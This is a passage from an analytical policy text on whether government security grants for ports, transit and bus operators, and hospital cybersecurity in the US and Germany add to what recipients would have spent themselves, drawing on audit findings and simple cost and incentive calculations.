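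A stronger argument for crowding out is that the third round of grants gave preference to facilities and vessels that the law already required to carry out security plans. The Maritime Transportation Security Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, made about 12,300 facilities and vessels draw up these plans and start carrying them out by July 2004. The Coast Guard put the cost at $7.3 billion over ten years. The third-round awards came in December 2003, seven months before the deadline.

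If the law requires a terminal to fence its quay by July, a grant for the fence in December mostly changes who pays for it. The grant might still bring the work forward a little, pay for a better fence or keep a struggling terminal open. The inspectors said that the goal of helping with the costs of the Act competed with that of protecting the most critical ports, but they gave no figure for how much of the money paid for measures the law already required.

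The reviewers also could not have calculated the programme's additionality from the files they read. They were checking the merits of the awards, and chose examples to illustrate particular faults. A handful of bad grants is weak evidence of how the recipients of all 572 would have behaved without the money. Somebody would have had to visit the firms that were turned down and see what they had built. There were many such firms, since the second and third rounds each drew more than 1,000 applications.

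### New rules for private firms

DHS soon barred Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) from the fourth round, then readmitted them for the fifth on condition that all private firms pay half the cost in cash. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow Up Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2006) found far fewer questionable private grants in the fifth round, though there were still some. One Fortune 500 company received almost $1 million for fences and surveillance at a refinery, and matched it. The company had recently reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.2 billion, so the grant equaled less than two hours of its profit.

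DHS had also improved how it selected projects. It now limited the programme to the 66 ports it considered riskiest, sorted them into four tiers with separate budgets, and gave extra points to projects that protected against bombs in small boats, under water or in vehicles on ferries. Reviewers also explained their decisions more often. But DHS still set no minimum score. Of the 132 funded projects, 20 had scored zero on all three threats, and they received $29.3 million, over a fifth of the total. Twelve of the 20 belonged to private firms, which received $4.2 million.

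Some of this came from a rule that DHS would only fund a project in full. When the next project on the list cost more than the money left in its tier, officials skipped to the next one they could afford. In one tier they went down to the 76th project, passing over 25 that ranked higher. One applicant received $3,110 for portable generators to run a set of security lights, although DHS had refused to pay for the lights.

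The inspectors suggested a minimum score in 2005 and recommended one in 2006. FEMA considered it in 2021 but made no change, so a project with an effectiveness score of 7 could still win a grant in 2024.

Another 2006 recommendation from the DHS Office of Inspector General came closest to addressing additionality. The office wanted private applicants to demonstrate how a federal grant would enhance their own security investments. DHS replied that it would ask every applicant to describe the effect of carrying out the project or not carrying it out. The office was right to leave the recommendation open, because an applicant can fully explain how a fence would reduce the risk without revealing whether it would have built the fence with its own money.

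### When the match disappeared

The government suspended the matching requirement between 2009 and 2011, which allows a rough test of its effect. GAO's *Port Security Grant Program* (2011) compared the share of grant money that the riskiest port areas had not assigned to any project. The share was 21.8% for the three funding rounds from late 2007 to 2009 that required a match and 3.5% for 2010, when none was required, even though the ports had had less time to find uses for the 2010 money. In one port area, applicants asked for twice the money available for 2011 while more than $9 million from 2008 and 2009 sat unused.

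Many applicants wanted the equipment when it was free but not when they had to pay a quarter or half of the price, so their projects would presumably not have gone ahead without a grant. GAO also heard that owners who already met the legal requirements were reluctant to spend their own money on further measures. This is the best sign in the audits that port grants can buy protection that owners would not have bought themselves, at least when the grants pay for measures beyond the legal minimum.

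This evidence is only suggestive, because the match was not the only thing affecting applicants. The match years overlapped with a severe recession, and grants took so long to arrive that applicants struggled to keep their share of the cost in their budgets. Because the rules kept changing, some applicants also held back projects, hoping the next round would not require a match, which would make the match look like more of a deterrent than it was. The figures combine public bodies with private firms, so they don't show a separate value for firms.

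A matching requirement does not ensure that a grant adds to a recipient's spending instead of replacing it, although GAO has argued that it does. A firm that already plans to build a fence will accept a grant for half the price. A 50% match turns away firms that value the fence at less than half its price, and those firms would never have built it alone. The projects that disappeared when private awards shrank after 2003 may therefore have included some of those least likely to be built without a grant.

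A matching requirement ensures that someone spending their own money thinks the equipment is worth at least part of its price. This is a useful check on what gets bought, but it doesn't show whether a refinery needed the grant.

The law allowed waivers for applicants who couldn't pay their share, but the process had 22 steps. FEMA had told applicants to expect an answer about 30 days after they sent in everything it needed, but approvals took 126 days on average, and one took 268. Of 31 requests under the procedure FEMA set out in 2009, officials approved 22 and refused one. The final stages, which went up to the Secretary of Homeland Security, took 52 days on average, and officials at those stages never reversed a recommendation to approve. One local grant manager said that the team reviewing projects in the area would probably not recommend any project that relied on a waiver.

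Recipients were also slow to draw the rest of the money. By September 2004, they had spent 21% of the $515 million awarded in the first three rounds and the related fund. By September 2011, they had drawn 23.6% of the nearly $1.7 billion awarded for 2006 to 2010. These figures understate the work done, because FEMA reimburses recipients only after they incur costs, and many don't pay their contractors until a project is finished.

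Recipients could not use another 24.3% of the grant money because ports had not yet chosen projects or because environmental and budget reviews were still under way. Houston had three years to build the second phase of a radio system, but only about 14 months were left when the money came through. If a firm that could afford its own fence waits for such a grant, the subsidy delays the security work it is meant to fund.

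### Expected and measured risk reduction

In 2011, the risk score in FEMA's formula had a serious flaw because it did not fully account for security improvements. Until that year, the model treated every port as equally vulnerable. The new version measured vulnerability by the number of ferry passengers, cruise passengers and foreign ships, plus a figure for hazardous cargo near people's homes. GAO pointed out that a port could put cameras on all its ferries without lowering its score, and could lower the ferry part only by carrying fewer passengers. A separate Coast Guard tool fed some improvements at individual sites into the model, but it missed projects that protected several sites at once. The same ports would therefore tend to stay at the top of the list regardless of how much was spent on their security.

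GAO recommended that the model account for past improvements, and DHS agreed. The change would make the risk scores more accurate, but it could also encourage crowding out. If a port's score fell whenever it bought protection, a terminal that paid for its own fence would reduce its port's chance of a grant, so it would have a reason to wait for the government to fund the fence instead.

From 2018 to 2024, FEMA awarded $690 million to projects in 82 port areas, eight of which received more than half the money. GAO found that 91% of the money went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce a key local vulnerability moderately or significantly.

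That 91% is a forecast that reviewers made from applications before any equipment was bought, so it doesn't measure what the projects achieved. It is also partly a result of the scoring. Local vulnerabilities count for 40% of the field score, so projects that reviewers expect to do little about them tend to lose, and the winners will rate well on that measure even if the reviewers' forecasts are poor.

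Evidence from completed projects is mostly anecdotal. GAO interviewed members of nine port security committees, and all nine said the grants had reduced risk. At one port, cameras and boats bought with grants helped catch a person who had dropped pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels. At another, recorded break-in attempts fell after a new barrier went up. People from four ports said the Coast Guard's risk tool showed an improvement after particular projects.

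These accounts are encouraging, but GAO warned that they could not be generalized to all ports, and the people it interviewed included grant applicants and recipients. Even the break-in count, the closest thing to a measurement, lacks a comparison with a similar port that has no barrier. Seven of the nine groups also said that the chance of a grant persuades companies to join the local security committee, a voluntary body that the Coast Guard relies on.

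In 2024, FEMA funded 326 port security projects and had no money for another 297 that it and the Coast Guard considered qualified. The programme's annual funding fell from $389 million in both 2008 and 2009 to $90 million in both 2024 and 2025. Some of the rejected applicants will have gone ahead at their own expense, so the rejections may have left fewer than 297 gaps in port security.

FEMA could estimate fairly cheaply how many projects would have gone ahead without a grant. It could follow Mello's study of police grants and compare applicants just above and just below the funding line in each port area. A Coast Guard officer could inspect each site to see whether a fence was there.

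The grants also buy equipment that wears out, but only about 9% of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to maintaining existing equipment and capabilities. Several ports complained that they could not get grants for replacements. At one of these ports, a grant-funded fire boat was near the end of its life after about 15 years in salt water. If nobody replaces it, the grant will have bought 15 years of real protection, but if the local authorities pay for a new boat themselves, they might have been able to buy the original without the grant.

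DHS has been slow to measure what the programme achieves. In 2006, after the programme had awarded over $700 million, the DHS Office of Inspector General wrote that it was unclear whether DHS knew how much risk the grants had reduced. A FEMA task force drafted 11 measures of effectiveness in 2010, but it had starting data for only two, and none was in use by late 2011.

In September 2025, FEMA was still introducing a tool called the Port Risk Assessment Methodology. People at each port would use it to record a starting level of risk, then update it every year as equipment and threats changed. This could give the programme its first consistent before-and-after figures. Those figures will combine the effects of the grants and of firms' own spending, unless the tool also records who paid for each improvement. The people recording the risk levels may also be applying for the next round of grants.

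## Transit and bus security grants

FEMA runs a separate federal grant programme for subways, city buses and ferries alongside the one for ports. The recipients are public agencies, but they can still use a grant to replace their own spending. The current terms, in DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program*, require no matching funds and include no "maintenance of effort" rule, which would make an agency keep up its own spending.

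### Patrols, dogs and cameras

Anyone can walk into a subway station, and transit agencies can't search every passenger, so much of the money pays for people to patrol and watch. GAO's *Transit Security* (2023) sorted the 437 grants that FEMA awarded from 2015 to 2021 by what they bought:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment | $211.5 million |
| Keeping existing police teams | $139.4 million |
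| Police overtime and extra patrols | $65.0 million |
| Infrastructure, such as vehicle barriers | $55.7 million |
| Training and exercises | $45.8 million |
| New police teams | $40.8 million |
| Public awareness campaigns | $34.6 million |
| Plans and risk assessments | $21.1 million |

The largest share of the equipment money went to cameras and other surveillance, and $39.3 million went to cybersecurity. For 2026, DHS offers grants for police teams that specialise in terrorism, each for up to three years: up to $150,000 a year for an explosives-detection dog and its handler, $500,000 for a four-person anti-terrorism patrol, and $600,000 for a mobile team that screens for bombs.

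More than half of the police money went to existing teams, which adds protection only if the agencies would otherwise have disbanded them. Agencies must submit a five-year plan showing how they will keep a team after the grant ends, but they may then apply for another grant for the same team. A convincing plan gives FEMA good reason to think the agency doesn't need that grant.

GAO interviewed all 23 agencies that won grants in 2021, and 18 said they also paid for security from other sources, such as their capital budgets or Department of Transportation grants. Eleven avoided requesting projects that would take a large share of the programme's funds. Twelve said they put police projects first because officers were critical to the system's security, and some added that officers were critical for identifying threats. So the agencies valued what the grants paid for, but we can't tell from these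 interviews what they would have bought without the grants.

### From competition to fixed shares

Between 117 and 120 agencies could apply each year from 2015 to 2021, and 48 won at least one grant during that period. An agency qualified if it served a city that had ever been eligible for federal high-risk city grants, or if it carried at least 100,000 passengers a day. It also needed a recent security plan and had to belong to a regional security working group.

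In 2021, FEMA gave each application up to 10 points for the transit agency's risk of terrorism and up to 14.7 points for the project, plus a small bonus for national priorities. Half of the risk score measured the likely consequences of an attack, mostly by counting passengers. The rest was split equally between threat and vulnerability. Rail counted for 95% of a transit agency's risk and buses for 5%. Officials could not explain to GAO why they used those exact weights, which their predecessors had chosen when the programme began.

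FEMA added a risk score to each project's quality score, so a poor project from a high-risk agency could outscore a good one from elsewhere. Officials then adjusted the ranking by hand. In 2021 they turned down 38 of the 93 applications that scored above the lowest-scoring one they funded. They removed some weak projects, cut police grants to one year, and moved money to agencies with lower risk. Removing weak projects was sensible, but applicants could not have known that officials would do any of this. Officials first told GAO that the Secretary of Homeland Security had asked in 2016 for options that spread the money more widely, but they later withdrew that explanation.

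The risk score also left out cyberattacks, which 15 of the 23 agencies named among their top threats. FEMA said the available data described cities rather than individual transit agencies, but GAO pointed out that FEMA's data on physical threats had the same limitation. Agencies could still win cybersecurity grants because such projects could earn points in the project score, but an agency facing more hackers got no extra points for risk.

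For 2026, DHS has replaced this contest with fixed amounts for 25 named agencies, chosen by ridership and city. The total is $88.35 million, close to the annual figure for 2015 to 2021 and about a quarter of the programme's peak. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority is due $31.7 million, more than a third of the total, and Dallas is due $396,051. If an agency doesn't apply, the others share its money. DHS planned to make the awards by 30 September and review the individual projects afterwards.

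This makes the programme much more like a formula grant. It prevents officials from choosing a worse application over a better one, but it also means agencies no longer have to compete. If an agency already spends more than its allocation on qualifying projects, the grant may not increase that spending, as with any capped grant.

### Awards without spending

DHS awarded about $755 million in transit grants for 2006 to 2008. By February 2009, agencies had spent about $21 million, or 3%, according to GAO's *Transit Security Grant Program* (2009). Agencies caused some of the delay because they could choose when to claim their money. But FEMA was also holding back $421 million, more than half of the total, until it finished its reviews.

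In the highest-risk regions, agencies with 2006 grants waited an average of 20 months for permission to start. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which chose the projects at the time, negotiated the details with agencies after announcing the awards. FEMA then had to check each project's effect on the environment and historic buildings, and had a backlog. Congress banned a match for the 2008 and 2009 grants, which caused further delay because some agencies had to redo their projects or budgets. One agency with $4 million for a security response centre got permission in June 2008, less than ten months before its deadline. FEMA later extended the 2006 grants by a year.

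FEMA had no system for tracking projects through these reviews. Its staff kept a spreadsheet that TSA could not see, and the spreadsheet's total for money on hold did not match FEMA's accounts. Neither agency had a way to measure whether the grants made passengers safer.

The rules could also discourage agencies from paying for their own security. TSA ranked types of project each year and favoured those at the top. Officials in one state complained that an agency that had already done the top-ranked work would struggle to win a grant for anything else. Another agency's staff said the rankings encouraged agencies to buy equipment they didn't want and wouldn't use.

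DHS has since carried out all seven recommendations in GAO's *Transit Security Grant Program* (2009). It added differences in vulnerability to the risk formula in 2012, set target times for environmental reviews and began monitoring grants every year. To measure effectiveness, FEMA and TSA agreed to track transit agencies' security training, which inspectors grade green, yellow or red.

DHS has fully carried out only one of the four recommendations in GAO's *Transit Security* (2023), by documenting the reasoning behind the risk model. In February 2026, GAO was still waiting to see whether FEMA's awards would follow its published rules. FEMA looked for data on cyber threats but concluded in 2024 that no suitable source covered every eligible agency.

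### Why attack counts reveal so little

These grants are hard to judge by counting attacks before and after them, because attacks are rare. GAO cites a tally of 20 fatal attacks on American public transport since 2016, half of them in 2020 and 2021. The programme is mainly meant to prevent attacks on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, and those are much rarer.

Suppose that 100 transit systems each have a 2% chance of a major attack over ten years, and that grants would cut this to 1%. The grants would halve the expected number of attacks, from two to one. But a decade with no attacks would have a 13% chance of happening without the grants and a 37% chance with them, so it would be only weak evidence that the grants had worked.

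A study would need data on about 70 attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard. At these rates, it would have to follow roughly 4,500 systems for ten years, half with grants and half without. The United States has far fewer large transit systems than that. The comparison would also be biased, because FEMA gives most of the money to the systems that terrorists are most likely to attack.

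Officials and auditors have used three substitutes. The simplest is to count outputs. DHS's targets for 2026 include 25 physical security improvements, 10 exercises, 1,000 trained staff and 10,000 hours of extra patrols. These figures can show that an agency did the work it was paid for, but a new lock and a reinforced tunnel could each count as one improvement.

Capability scores come closer to measuring protection, since a well-trained workforce should handle an attack better. But training and exercises received only about 7% of the money from 2015 to 2021, so a training score is little help in judging the other 93%. The vulnerability part of FEMA's 2021 risk model used a broader set of inspection scores, covering plans, training, public awareness, drills and risk assessments, but an agency could install hundreds of cameras without improving any of those scores.

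The remaining substitute is testimony, such as GAO's interviews with the 23 agencies. Transit staff's views are useful because they know which entrances are unguarded and which cameras are broken. But they also want more grants, and they know no more than anyone else about which attacks were prevented.

### How likely an attack would have to be

A break-even calculation avoids having to estimate the chance of an attack. It works out how high that chance would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and leaves officials to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower. If a measure costs *C*, reduces the chance of an attack by a fraction *r*, and the attack would cause losses of *L*, the break-even chance is

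*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a $10 million measure would halve the chance of an attack on a station that would cause $1 billion in losses. Then *p* is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%, so the measure is worth buying if the chance of an attack over its life would be above 2% without it. If the measure lasts ten years, that is about one chance in 500 each year.

Break-even analysis is most useful for extreme cases. If a barrier at a quiet bus depot pays off only when the chance of an attack is above 60%, officials can reject it without intelligence about the threat. A cheap lock on the door of a subway control room might break even at a chance of one in 100,000, so it is easy to approve. For results in between, such as 2%, officials still have to guess whether the actual chance is higher, and reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

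The answer also depends heavily on *r*. If the $10 million measure reduces the chance of an attack by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even chance rises to 10%. If it stops half of all attackers but half of those go on to bomb another station, the country gets only half the benefit, and the break-even chance is 4%. FEMA could replace some of this guesswork with tests, such as hiding practice explosives in stations and recording how often the dogs find them.

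A chance of attack that looks plausible for one station may imply an implausible number of attacks across a whole programme. The $614 million that FEMA awarded from 2015 to 2021 would pay for about 60 measures at $10 million each. Suppose each measure protects a different station and breaks even only if that station has a 2% chance of a billion-dollar attack over the life of the equipment. All 60 together then break even only if the expected number of such attacks across those stations, without the measures, is 1.2. Officials who approve projects one at a time could easily miss this.

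The formula also assumes that agencies would not have bought the measure without the grant. If half of the funded agencies would have bought it anyway, the government pays for two measures to get one additional measure, and the break-even chance doubles to 4%. If all of them would have bought it, the grants never break even, however likely an attack is.

### Private bus companies

The closest programme for private firms is much smaller. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Intercity Bus Security Grant Program* offers $1.9 million to companies that run long-distance or charter buses to high-risk cities. DHS expected to make 18 awards, averaging about $106,000. Past grants have paid for fences, cameras that staff can watch live, and devices that can disable a bus remotely.

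Unlike a public transit agency, a bus company must pay half the cost of a project in cash, so it has a reason to control costs. If a $100,000 project ends up costing $120,000, the government still pays only $50,000 and the company pays $70,000. If it costs $80,000, each pays $40,000.

A company generally can't count routine running costs, such as the wages of its existing guards, toward its half of the cost. Nor can it claim for work done before the award, except for up to $1,500 for help writing the application. Like the Dutch rule for small firms, these rules don't exclude purchases the company was already planning, and they give it a reason to delay those purchases until it hears about the grant.

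Applicants also need a vulnerability assessment and a security plan from the past three years. These should help them choose better equipment, as the police advice did in Merseyside, though the paperwork may deter the smallest operators. In 2025, DHS received 28 applications and approved 21, which leaves too few rejected companies for a comparison like Mello's.

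## Hospital cybersecurity: subsidies first, penalties later

In March 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed giving hospitals money for computer security first, and later cutting the Medicare payments of those that still lacked it. Hospitals would have found this harder to ignore than a bus company finds a security grant, which it can simply turn down. According to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a group that shares information about cyber threats, HHS thought hospitals might lack incentives to make cybersecurity a priority. A hospital whose computers fail loses money, but much of the harm falls on patients who have to go elsewhere and on the neighbouring hospitals that take them in.

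### The 2024 budget proposal

Two months earlier, HHS had published two lists of voluntary security goals. *HHS Health Care Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, a guide by the law firm Mintz, lists ten "essential" goals, such as encryption, basic staff training, closing the accounts of people who leave, and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The ten "enhanced" goals include testing defences and dividing a network into segments, so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. The budget request proposed tying money and penalties to both lists.

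| Fiscal years | Money | Maximum penalty for most hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | $800 million for about 2,000 high-needs hospitals to adopt essential practices | None |
| 2029–2030 | $500 million for all hospitals to adopt enhanced practices | The whole of Medicare's annual payment increase |
| 2031 onwards | None | The whole increase, plus 1% off base payments |

The annual increase raises Medicare's rates to keep up with the prices hospitals pay for staff and supplies. Until 2031 the penalties would apply only to hospitals without the essential practices, but after that Medicare could require the enhanced ones too. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, could lose at most 1% of their payments, including any penalties under the same Medicare reporting programme. CHIME (2024), an association of health technology executives, noted that all $1.3 billion would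 come from the trust fund that pays Medicare's hospital bills.

Dividing $800 million among 2,000 hospitals gives an average of $400,000 each over two years. As a rough comparison, NetSec.news' *New York’s New Cybersecurity Rules for General Hospitals* reports New York State's cost estimates for its own hospital security rule as $50,000 to $200,000 a year for hospitals with fewer than 10 beds, $200,000 to $500,000 for those with 10 to 100 beds, and up to $2 million for larger ones. At those rates, $400,000 would pay for two years of security at a very small hospital, 40% to 100% of it at a medium-sized one, and as little as 10% at a large one.

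These percentages are approximate because New York's rule differs from the HHS list. The bigger problem is that the hospital still needs to pay its security staff in the third year. If 5,000 hospitals shared the later $500 million equally, each would get $100,000, which it would have to spend on a further set of practices.

### How a later penalty changes the decision

Let *c* be the yearly cost of a security programme, *b* the yearly losses it saves the hospital, and *p* the yearly penalty for going without it. A hospital that looks only at its own finances will buy the programme if *b* ≥ *c* when there is no penalty, and if *b* + *p* ≥ *c* when there is one.

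Suppose the programme costs $500,000 a year and saves the hospital $200,000, for a net cost of $300,000. A $400,000 grant would cover that for 16 months. Suppose also that Medicare pays the hospital $20 million a year and is about to raise its rates by 3%. From 2029, going without the essential practices could cost the hospital $600,000 a year, and from 2031 another $200,000. Even with the grant long gone, the hospital will pay a net $300,000 a year to avoid losing $600,000.

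The penalty also makes the grant less necessary. This hospital would adopt the practices in 2029 without the grant, so the money buys at most two extra years of protection, much as some HITECH payments brought forward electronic records that hospitals would have bought later. The grant is easier to justify for hospitals that are short of cash. Helping hospitals pay for the practices first also makes it politically easier to justify fining those that lack them.

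The penalty is weakest at the smallest hospitals. At a critical access hospital with $8 million in Medicare payments, the maximum cut is $80,000 a year, well below the $300,000 gap in the example. Even if its security programme cost less than the one in the example, the hospital might reasonably take the grant, accept the penalty and never build a lasting programme. However, Medicare generally pays these hospitals according to their costs, so it already covers part of their security spending.

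A future penalty also works only if hospitals believe it will be imposed. If the hospital in the example thinks the cuts have less than a 50% chance of going ahead, its expected loss drops below $300,000 and it is better off waiting. Hospitals can also lobby against the penalty to try to make the cuts less likely.

### The Wyden–Warner bill

In September 2024, US Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced the *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024*. It offered the same $800 million and $500 million over the same years, but with smaller penalties that rose in steps. The last column shows the cost to a hospital with $20 million in base payments.

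| Fiscal year | Taken off the annual increase | Taken off base payments | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.25 points | None | $50,000 |
| 2030 | 0.5 points | 0.25% | $150,000 |
| 2031 | 0.75 points | 0.5% | $250,000 |
| 2032 | 1 point | 0.75% | $350,000 |
| 2033 onwards | 1 point | 1% | $400,000 |

Based on these cuts alone, the hospital with a $300,000 gap would do better to pay the penalty until 2032. It might keep paying even longer, because avoiding the cuts from 2031 would require the enhanced practices, which would cost more. Each cut would last only one year and would not lower the rates Medicare uses to calculate later payments. Under the budget request, the same hospital could have faced a penalty large enough to justify closing the gap in 2029.

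Besides the Medicare cuts, the senators' bill would require HHS to write minimum security standards, with stricter ones for organisations whose failure would badly disrupt health care or threaten national security. The standards would cover hospitals as well as insurers, payment processors and other contractors that handle patient data. An organisation that wilfully neglected the standards and did not correct the problem would face a fine of at least $250,000.

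These standards would take effect two years after the bill became law. If Congress had passed it in late 2024, they would have applied from late 2026, around the time the first grants became available. The grants would then have paid hospitals to do what the law already required, as some port grants did in 2003.

The bill required much more checking than the port or transit programmes. Every year, each organisation would have to analyse its risks and test in a realistic exercise whether it could recover from an attack. Its chief executive and head of information security would have to sign and publish online a statement that the organisation met the standards. Anyone who knowingly submitted a false statement could go to prison for up to 10 years. An independent auditor would also inspect each organisation annually, although HHS could waive the inspection where the burden far outweighed the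 benefit.

HHS would audit at least 20 organisations a year, starting four years after the bill passed. At that minimum rate, auditing 5,000 hospitals once each would take 250 years, even if HHS audited no other organisations. It would focus on important organisations and those with complaints or past violations, but most hospitals would depend on auditors they hired and paid themselves. Those auditors would have to meet independence rules set by the HHS inspector general.

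Taxpayers would help hospitals buy security, but the health industry would cover the government's part of this oversight through user fees. The fees would be capped at $40 million in 2026 and $50 million in 2027, with small rises in the cap for inflation after that. Each organisation's share would depend on its revenue relative to total US health spending, roughly $5 trillion a year, so a hospital with revenue of $100 million would pay about $1,000.

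Hospitals could request money for essential practices in 2027 and 2028 but would not have to attest to having them until 2029. Paying early helps hospitals that can't afford to spend first and claim later. One weakness of this schedule is that a hospital could receive its share, make little progress and then pay a $50,000 penalty.

### The hospitals' objections

In *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget* (2024), the American Hospital Association opposed the budget request before Congress, arguing that hospitals were not the main source of the risk. Over 95% of the largest health data breaches in 2023, those exposing more than a million records, involved contractors and other non-hospital organisations, including the federal agency that runs Medicare.

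In early 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, slowed payments to hospitals and doctors for weeks. No hospital could have prevented it by training its own staff. As in Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, a hospital gets less from its own defences when it depends on a careless partner. The budget request did little about those partners. The Wyden–Warner bill addressed the problem better because its standards also covered contractors, although its grants did not.

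The 95% figure is still weaker evidence about hospitals than it seems. The list includes only breaches of more than a million records, so a hospital with records on 300,000 patients can't appear on it, however bad its security is, but a contractor that serves hundreds of hospitals easily can. The list also counts exposed records, so it would omit an attack that shut down an emergency department for a week without exposing any. Comparing the risks would require knowing how much care patients missed because of attacks on hospitals and how much because of attacks on their suppliers.

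The American Hospital Association also complained that the benefit per hospital would be "extremely limited". The New York estimates support this for large hospitals, since the average first payment might cover only a tenth of their costs over two years. But it is an exaggeration for a hospital with a few dozen beds, at least while the grants last. Large hospitals are more likely to be able to afford security themselves, so giving them a small grant is not obviously a mistake.

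Its third objection was that penalties would take away money hospitals need to fight cybercrime. It opposed treating hospitals "as if they were at fault for the success of hackers". But a fine for a missing fire door doesn't imply that the owner is an arsonist, and a hospital that adopts the practices avoids the penalty. Healthcare Dive quoted Wyden as saying that the industry has "some of the worst cybersecurity practices in the nation".

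The worry about money is harder to dismiss. A hospital that fails to comply because it can't find $300,000 might lose $600,000 the next year, leaving it even less able to comply. The senators' bill let HHS excuse a hospital in serious hardship, generally for up to five years. Its examples of hardship were natural disasters, bankruptcy, poor internet access and attacks that disrupt Medicare claims. A hospital that was only short of money would have to persuade officials that its situation was similar. HHS would need a test loose enough to spare hospitals that could not comply, but strict enough to keep others from pleading poverty.

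Congress did not adopt the president's budget request, and the Wyden–Warner bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The same month, HHS published a proposal to tighten the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, by requiring encryption and multifactor authentication in most cases. Mintz had pointed out that the existing rule did not expressly require multifactor authentication. The proposal contained no grants to cover the cost.

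Congress took a different route in July 2025 when it created a $50 billion, five-year fund for rural health, which states may use for cybersecurity. The fund is far larger than the $1.3 billion HHS had wanted, but cybersecurity has to compete with recruiting doctors and rural hospitals' many other needs, and the fund includes no penalty for hospitals that stay insecure.

### New York's hospital rule

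New York combined funding with regulation. In 2024 its health department required general hospitals to set up cybersecurity programmes based on their own risk assessments. Hospitals had until October 2, 2025 to meet all the requirements (Nixon Peabody, *New York cybersecurity regulations for general hospitals take effect October 2, 2025*, 2025). The rules cover about 195 hospitals, according to the security company Clearwater. Each must appoint a chief information security officer, test its systems every year, control who has access and oversee its suppliers.

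Hospitals must also report a cybersecurity incident to the state within 72 hours. The first draft gave them two hours, but the department extended the deadline after public comments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *General Hospital Cybersecurity Requirements Take Effect in New York* (2024). In the first hours of an attack, staff may not know what has happened, and they have more urgent work than writing a report.

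To help with costs, the state made $650 million available through two rounds of its grant programme for health facilities, according to Mondaq's *General Hospital Cybersecurity Requirements Take Effect in New York*. Hospitals could apply from January 2024, months before the final rule. Shared equally among 195 hospitals, the money would be $3.3 million each, about eight times the average first payment in the federal proposal. But the grants covered technology in general, including cybersecurity, so a hospital could spend its award on a new records system and still have to find the money for security.

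It is unclear how much security New York got for this money. Since the rule compels every general hospital to act, comparing hospitals with and without grants would mainly show whether the grants led to better or earlier work. The 72-hour reports should eventually provide a useful count of incidents, but no equally complete record exists from before the rule. Hospitals that install better monitoring may also report more attacks because they notice more. A comparison with hospitals in a neighbouring state would be more informative, particularly if it measured days of disrupted care.

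### Germany's Hospital Future Act

Germany implemented both a subsidy and a later penalty on a larger scale. Its Hospital Future Act of October 2020 provided up to €4.3 billion for digital technology in hospitals. heise online's *What the hospital reform means for digitalization in hospitals* reports about 6,000 projects and a federal contribution of €3 billion, or 70% of the total.

The draft law allowed hospital owners to pay part of the other 30%. In its *Stellungnahme der Deutschen Krankenhausgesellschaft für die Formulierungshilfe der Koalitionsfraktionen* (2020), the German Hospital Federation (DKG) rejected any contribution from the hospitals and wanted the states to cover the full 30%. A hospital that pays nothing has little reason to turn down equipment it hardly needs, as the unmatched port grants showed.

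At least 15% of each grant had to go to information security. Across the whole €4.3 billion, that comes to about €645 million, or €350,000 for each of the country's 1,841 hospitals. The amount per hospital is close to the average first payment HHS proposed in the United States. Such an earmark stops a hospital from spending the whole grant on more visible things, such as tablets for nurses, but the hospital can still move its old security budget elsewhere.

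The government also counted some spending toward the security quota that would have happened anyway. The Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, the federal agency that administered the fund, suggested in its *Empfehlung zur Umsetzung von IT-Sicherheitsmaßnahmen* that up to 5 of the 15 percentage points could come from security functions inseparable from the new clinical software, or up to 8 from optional security modules. If every medication system comes with password controls, a hospital that buys one gets them with or without a quota. New digital services also give attackers more to break into, so part of the security money may only have offset risks that the rest of the grant created.

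The penalty began on 1 January 2025. Under GKV-Spitzenverband and DKG's *Digitalisierungsabschlags-Vereinbarung* (2024), an agreement between the public health insurers and the hospitals, a hospital loses up to 2% of its bill for every inpatient if it doesn't offer all the listed digital services. The average German hospital has revenue of about €80 million, so the full penalty could approach €1.6 million a year. A hospital that received the average grant of roughly €2.3 million but did nothing could lose that much within about two years.

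This penalty is a much stronger incentive than anything in the Wyden–Warner bill, but it does not cover IT security, which was a separate category of funding. The listed services include patient portals, electronic treatment records and medication management. A hospital that had all of them would keep its full payments even if its defences were poor.

The German health ministry paid for repeated surveys that score each hospital's digital progress out of 100. *Ergebnisse der zweiten nationalen Reifegradmessung deutscher Krankenhäuser 2024* (Amelung, Angelkorte et al., 2025) reports on 1,592 hospitals. The average score rose from 33.3 in 2021 to 42.4 in 2024, and the IT security score rose by a similar amount, 9.5 points, to 55.9%. Individual hospitals' security scores ranged from 4.3% to 98.5%, so some still had almost none of the measures on the questionnaire after three years of grants.

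Privately owned hospitals improved their overall scores by 7.8 points, compared with 10.1 points for public ones, although the grants made up a similar share of planned technology investment in both groups. Private owners may have been less keen to add their own effort to the government's. But they also run smaller hospitals on average, and small hospitals made less progress than large ones.

Hospitals' spending on running their computer systems rose from 2.4% to 2.6% of operating costs. This is weak evidence that hospitals did not use the grants to replace their own money, since the figure might have fallen if they had. It is weak because the grants mostly paid for investment, and a hospital could have cut its own investment without changing its running costs.

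Amelung and colleagues said they could not yet judge the effect of the subsidies. Every hospital in the survey had received money, so there was no valid comparison group, and in 2024 many projects were unfinished. The hospitals also rated themselves. The German states paid out the grants at different times, which might still help researchers judge the effect. If hospitals in states that paid early improved sooner than similar hospitals elsewhere, the money probably made a difference.

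The average score had reached 55.0 by 2026, according to DKG's *Krankenhäuser treiben Digitalisierung voran* (2026). The annual gain doubled, from about 3 points between 2021 and 2024 to more than 6 between 2024 and 2026. The 2% penalty began in the second period, when many hospitals also finished their grant-funded projects. Both the threat of the penalty and the finished projects would raise the score, so the faster gain can't be credited to the penalty alone.

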